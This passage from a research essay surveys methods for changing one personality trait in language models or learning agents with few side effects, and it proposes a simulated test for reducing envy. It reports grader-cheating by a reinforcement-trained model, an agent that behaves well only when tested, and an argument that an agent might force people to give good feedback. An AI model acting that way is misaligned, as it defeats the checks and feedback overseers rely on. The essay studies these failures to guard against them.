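Chen and Arditi's ability tests could not detect changes in other traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured how often three models complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on examples of hallucination had made the models much more vulnerable to attacks. Adding the hallucination vector during that training cut the success rate of attacks from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet all three models still had hallucination scores of 70% or more, so the vector had changed refusals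 far more than the trait it was built for.

The safety tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy. In the largest model, the score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why so much of the trait remained.

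A simpler version uses words instead of a vector. Engineers prompt the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the prompt afterward. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can affect other habits. When researchers used it to stop models from picking up Spanish, it also changed how strongly they learned to write in capital letters, for reasons nobody understands.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on nine tasks, each of which taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one task, a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, all in French, was supposed to pick up the French but not the hostility that training on such advice tends to produce. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one. After training with inoculation prompts, later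 prompts that resembled them could bring the unwanted trait back. The paper's own method, which supplies the unwanted trait through a removable set of weight changes, did best on average, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure it was better than the others.

### Adding and subtracting adapters

An adapter is a small, removable set of weight changes. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter stores two thin grids whose product gives the change to every weight. Together, the two thin grids contain about 3% as many numbers as the full grid.

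*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters that raise or lower each Big Five trait in six models. For each one, a larger model wrote pairs of answers, one high in the trait and one low, following instructions to keep the other four traits constant. The smaller model then learned to prefer one answer in each pair. A designer can add the resulting weight changes Δ to the original weights *W* at any strength *s*:

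new *W* = *W* + *s*₁Δ₁ + *s*₂Δ₂.

A strength of 0.5 makes half the change, and a strength of −1 reverses it. (Sun, Baek and Kim, in *Personality Vector*, used a similar method, subtracting a model's original weights from those of a version fine-tuned for a trait.)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the model the team tested most fully, every adapter changed its target trait more than any other, whereas in Bhandari's experiment on a similar model, the openness vector had changed two other traits more than openness. The adapters still had side effects. When the team combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, those two traits stayed close to the levels each adapter had produced alone, but the other three were harder to predict. The model's ability held up at moderate strengths. With five adapters at once, it was likely to drop when their total strength exceeded about 2, though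 the limit seemed higher for larger models.

The team also canceled a side effect. Raising agreeableness made Llama harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. When they raised conscientiousness too and adjusted both strengths, the model gave fewer harmful answers and its refusals of harmless requests barely increased. The sensitivity matrix predicts this kind of cancellation.

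Some of the side effects came from the training procedure itself. The team trained a control adapter with instructions to leave all five traits alone. The control had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness adapter on how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly corrected it. Without that control, an experimenter would have attributed the whole change to agreeableness.

Questionnaires can also show side effects that aren't real. An anonymous website, *Personality in weight space*, reports tests of 134 trait adapters on another small model. Without an adapter, the model rated ordinary statements about itself 4.64 out of 5 on average, and statements worded the opposite way 2.88. If its answers had been consistent, the second average would have been about 1.4. An adapter that only made this model agree more often could therefore appear to change several traits.

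### Penalising other changes

Another approach is to penalise a model during training whenever its other behaviour changes. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities *p* that the original model gives to each possible output with the probabilities *q* that the new model gives:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. If the new model does the same, the penalty is 0. If it refuses 50% of the time, the penalty is 0.37, and if it refuses 10% of the time, the penalty is 1.76.

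In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty like this only to the model's ordinary answers, while training it under a special prompt. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems, with a grader that the model could fool. After normal training, the model cheated in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, and about as often when the prompt forbade cheating. With the penalty, it never cheated in more than 0.2% of its answers. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38% to 44%, almost as much as without the penalty (45%). A more common penalty, which applies to the training answers themselves, also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 41%.

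In Riché's comparison, however, a KL penalty on unrelated conversations did worst overall. The penalty discourages every change in those conversations, including the one the designer wants. This didn't matter for Zhao's programmers, who wanted better code and no other change. In another of Zhao's experiments, the team trained Qwen to mention goblins under one prompt. The same habit had once spread through an OpenAI chatbot after the company rewarded creature metaphors in a "nerdy" character. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% of answers to under 5%, without reducing them under the training prompt.

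This result is useful for confining a habit, but a trait has to appear in many situations. If a designer penalised all changes outside the training room, the agent might become less envious only in that room. The penalty should instead cover situations where envy plays no part, and the designer has to know which situations those are.

General limits on how much the weights can change seem less useful. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give dangerous advice on one subject and measured how far the habit spread to others. Using smaller adapters or penalising large weights reduced the spread mainly by making the models learn less of the habit. Training only the last three layers limited the spread better than training only the first three. If training raised dangerous medical advice from 50% to 84% of answers, and dangerous advice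 about home repairs started at 20%, the team's fitted lines imply that the home-repair figure would rise to about 42% with the first three layers trained, but only 32% with the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the habit spread to new subjects nearly in full.

### Steering only when needed

Ordinary steering changes the activations at every word, even when the model is already behaving well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steered only when a model drifted out of character. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a bard, and subtracted its average activations in those roles from its activations as a normal assistant. The result is a direction that measures how assistant-like the model is at any moment. If its position *p* along that direction falls below a threshold τ, the system raises it to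 τ, and otherwise does nothing:

new *p* = max(*p*, τ).

In two models, this method cut harmful answers to role-playing tricks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. These figures probably overstate the benefit slightly, because the team used the same tests to pick the best of many settings. But the chosen settings also worked in long conversations. In one, a user became convinced that he was discovering a new kind of mind. Steering kept the model's replies measured, whereas without it the model called him a pioneer.

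In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) also chose which activations to change. Their system leaves an activation alone if its current value is more typical of harmless text than of toxic text. With the same limit on lost ability, it reduced toxic output in one model from 6.5% to 0.5%, while a method that chose only when to steer reached 3.5%.

Neither experiment tried to change a single personality trait. Lu's method keeps the model's whole usual character in place, so it can prevent an unwanted change but can't make that character less envious. Fereidouni's method could in principle work for envy, if envious moments are as easy to recognise in the activations as toxic ones.

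### Adjusting a brainlike agent

The effects of preventative steering would probably not last in a brainlike agent, which learns from its own actions and never stops learning. While the vector was in place, the agent would practise the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues mention a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where inoculation prompts can lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies. After the designer removed the vector, the agent would learn the trait again if its rewards still favoured it, so the designer would have to change the rewards.

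Changing several reward weights together could make their side effects cancel out, but each trial may require raising a new agent from the start. With 20 drives and ten agents per setting, measuring each weight's effect takes 210 agents, including ten with unchanged weights. Testing every pair of weights takes another 1,900.

It is much cheaper to change the reward in copies of an adult agent, but old habits and values will persist for a while. Suppose an envious agent has learned that sabotaging a richer neighbour is worth 4 points, because it relieves envy. The designer then removes the envy, so that sabotage only costs the agent 1 point in effort. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate after *n* more attempts is

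−1 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which first falls below zero after 16 attempts. An agent that plans ahead might stop sooner. But if envy had taught the agent to avoid its neighbour, it might never find out that his company had stopped hurting.

Waiting for old habits such as envy to fade is also risky, because it gives the agent more time to find flaws in its new rewards. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued learning makes an agent's motivations match its reward function more and more closely, until the agent exploits errors in that function. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the agent might force people to give good feedback.

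### A test for lowering envy

An experimenter could start with simulated societies of simple learning agents that share a food supply. Each agent would have innate drives for food, safety and approval, along with innate sympathy, guilt and envy, and would learn everything else. The strength of envy would vary between societies, at 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its original value. Several levels are necessary because a side effect might appear only below a certain level, or might reverse as envy is reduced further.

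The societies at 100% are the untouched controls. A second set of controls should change an unrelated weight, such as hunger, by the same proportions. If fairness falls as much in those societies as in the ones with less envy, the cause may be changing the rewards at all, rather than reducing envy. The experimenter should also place single edited agents in otherwise normal societies, since one envious agent was enough to protect the food supply in Hughes's experiment.

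Every society would then face the same panel of tests, fixed in advance.

| Trait or ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Envy (the target) | How much food an agent gives up to destroy a richer stranger's food |
| Standing up for itself | Whether it refuses bad offers, both from strangers and from regular partners |
| Fairness between others | How it divides food between two strangers |
| Sympathy | How much it pays to spare another agent an injury |
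| Honesty | Whether it reports a food source truthfully when a lie would pay |
| Caution and curiosity | Which gambles it takes, and how much unknown ground it explores |
| Understanding of envy | How well it predicts that an unedited agent will sabotage a rival |
| General ability | How much food it finds, and how fast it learns a new task |

The experimenter should also decide beforehand what counts as success. One possible rule is that envy must fall by at least half, while nothing else on the panel may change by more than a quarter of the normal spread (one standard deviation) between untouched societies. The whole margin of error for each of these other changes must lie within that limit, because a small experiment can easily miss a large change.

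This requires many random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a simulation. Agents in one society influence each other, so each society counts as a single result. With 30 societies at each strength, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about half the normal spread, twice the limit. With 125 societies, the margin roughly equals the limit, so a trait could pass only if its measured change were almost exactly zero. With 500, the margin is about an eighth of the spread, so a trait could pass with a small measured change. Testing five strengths would then take 2,500 societies, which is feasible for small simulated agents but probably not for brainlike ones.

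Next, the experimenter would vary envy together with one other drive. Suppose removing envy lowers the fairness score by 2 and doubling guilt raises it by 3. If the effects add up, doing both should raise the score by 1. If the score falls by 1 instead, the two drives interact, and the experimenter can't predict their combined effect from their separate ones. Guilt, sympathy and approval are the most important drives to test with envy, because a designer would rely on them to keep an agent fair without it.

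Finally, researchers should test the chosen strength on new societies in environments they didn't use to choose it. Food might be scarce, some agents might start with better tools, or no agent might be able to see who did what. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) follows a similar procedure for language models, choosing a steering strength that keeps the loss of ability within a limit and then confirming it on separate data.

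### What the test could miss

The panel could miss rare behaviour. If an agent does nothing terrible in 1,000 trials, the true rate of terrible behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%. The panel would also miss any trait it doesn't measure, though reading a random sample of the agents' lives might reveal a few of these.

Some behaviour takes time to develop. An agent without innate envy could still learn to resent successful rivals because they keep taking its food, but this might require a longer life than the simulation allows.

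The hardest side effects to find are those that appear only when an agent has more power or knowledge. A simulated agent that can't obtain drugs will never show that it would drug a friend to make him happy. One that would behave well just to pass a test won't do so unless it knows it is being tested. An agent without envy might share food fairly among equals but let a single ally take control of everything, because it no longer minds having less. Researchers would never see this in a small society with nothing to take control of.

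The experimenter could repeat the test with increasingly capable agents and check whether the side effects grow. Some evidence suggests that results can carry over between systems. Mukherjee and colleagues used four language models to predict how far a habit would spread in a fifth. Their predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. But the models were all fairly small, and the predictions required knowing how strongly the fifth had already learned the habit. Such predictions offer little help with an agent that can do things no earlier agent could.
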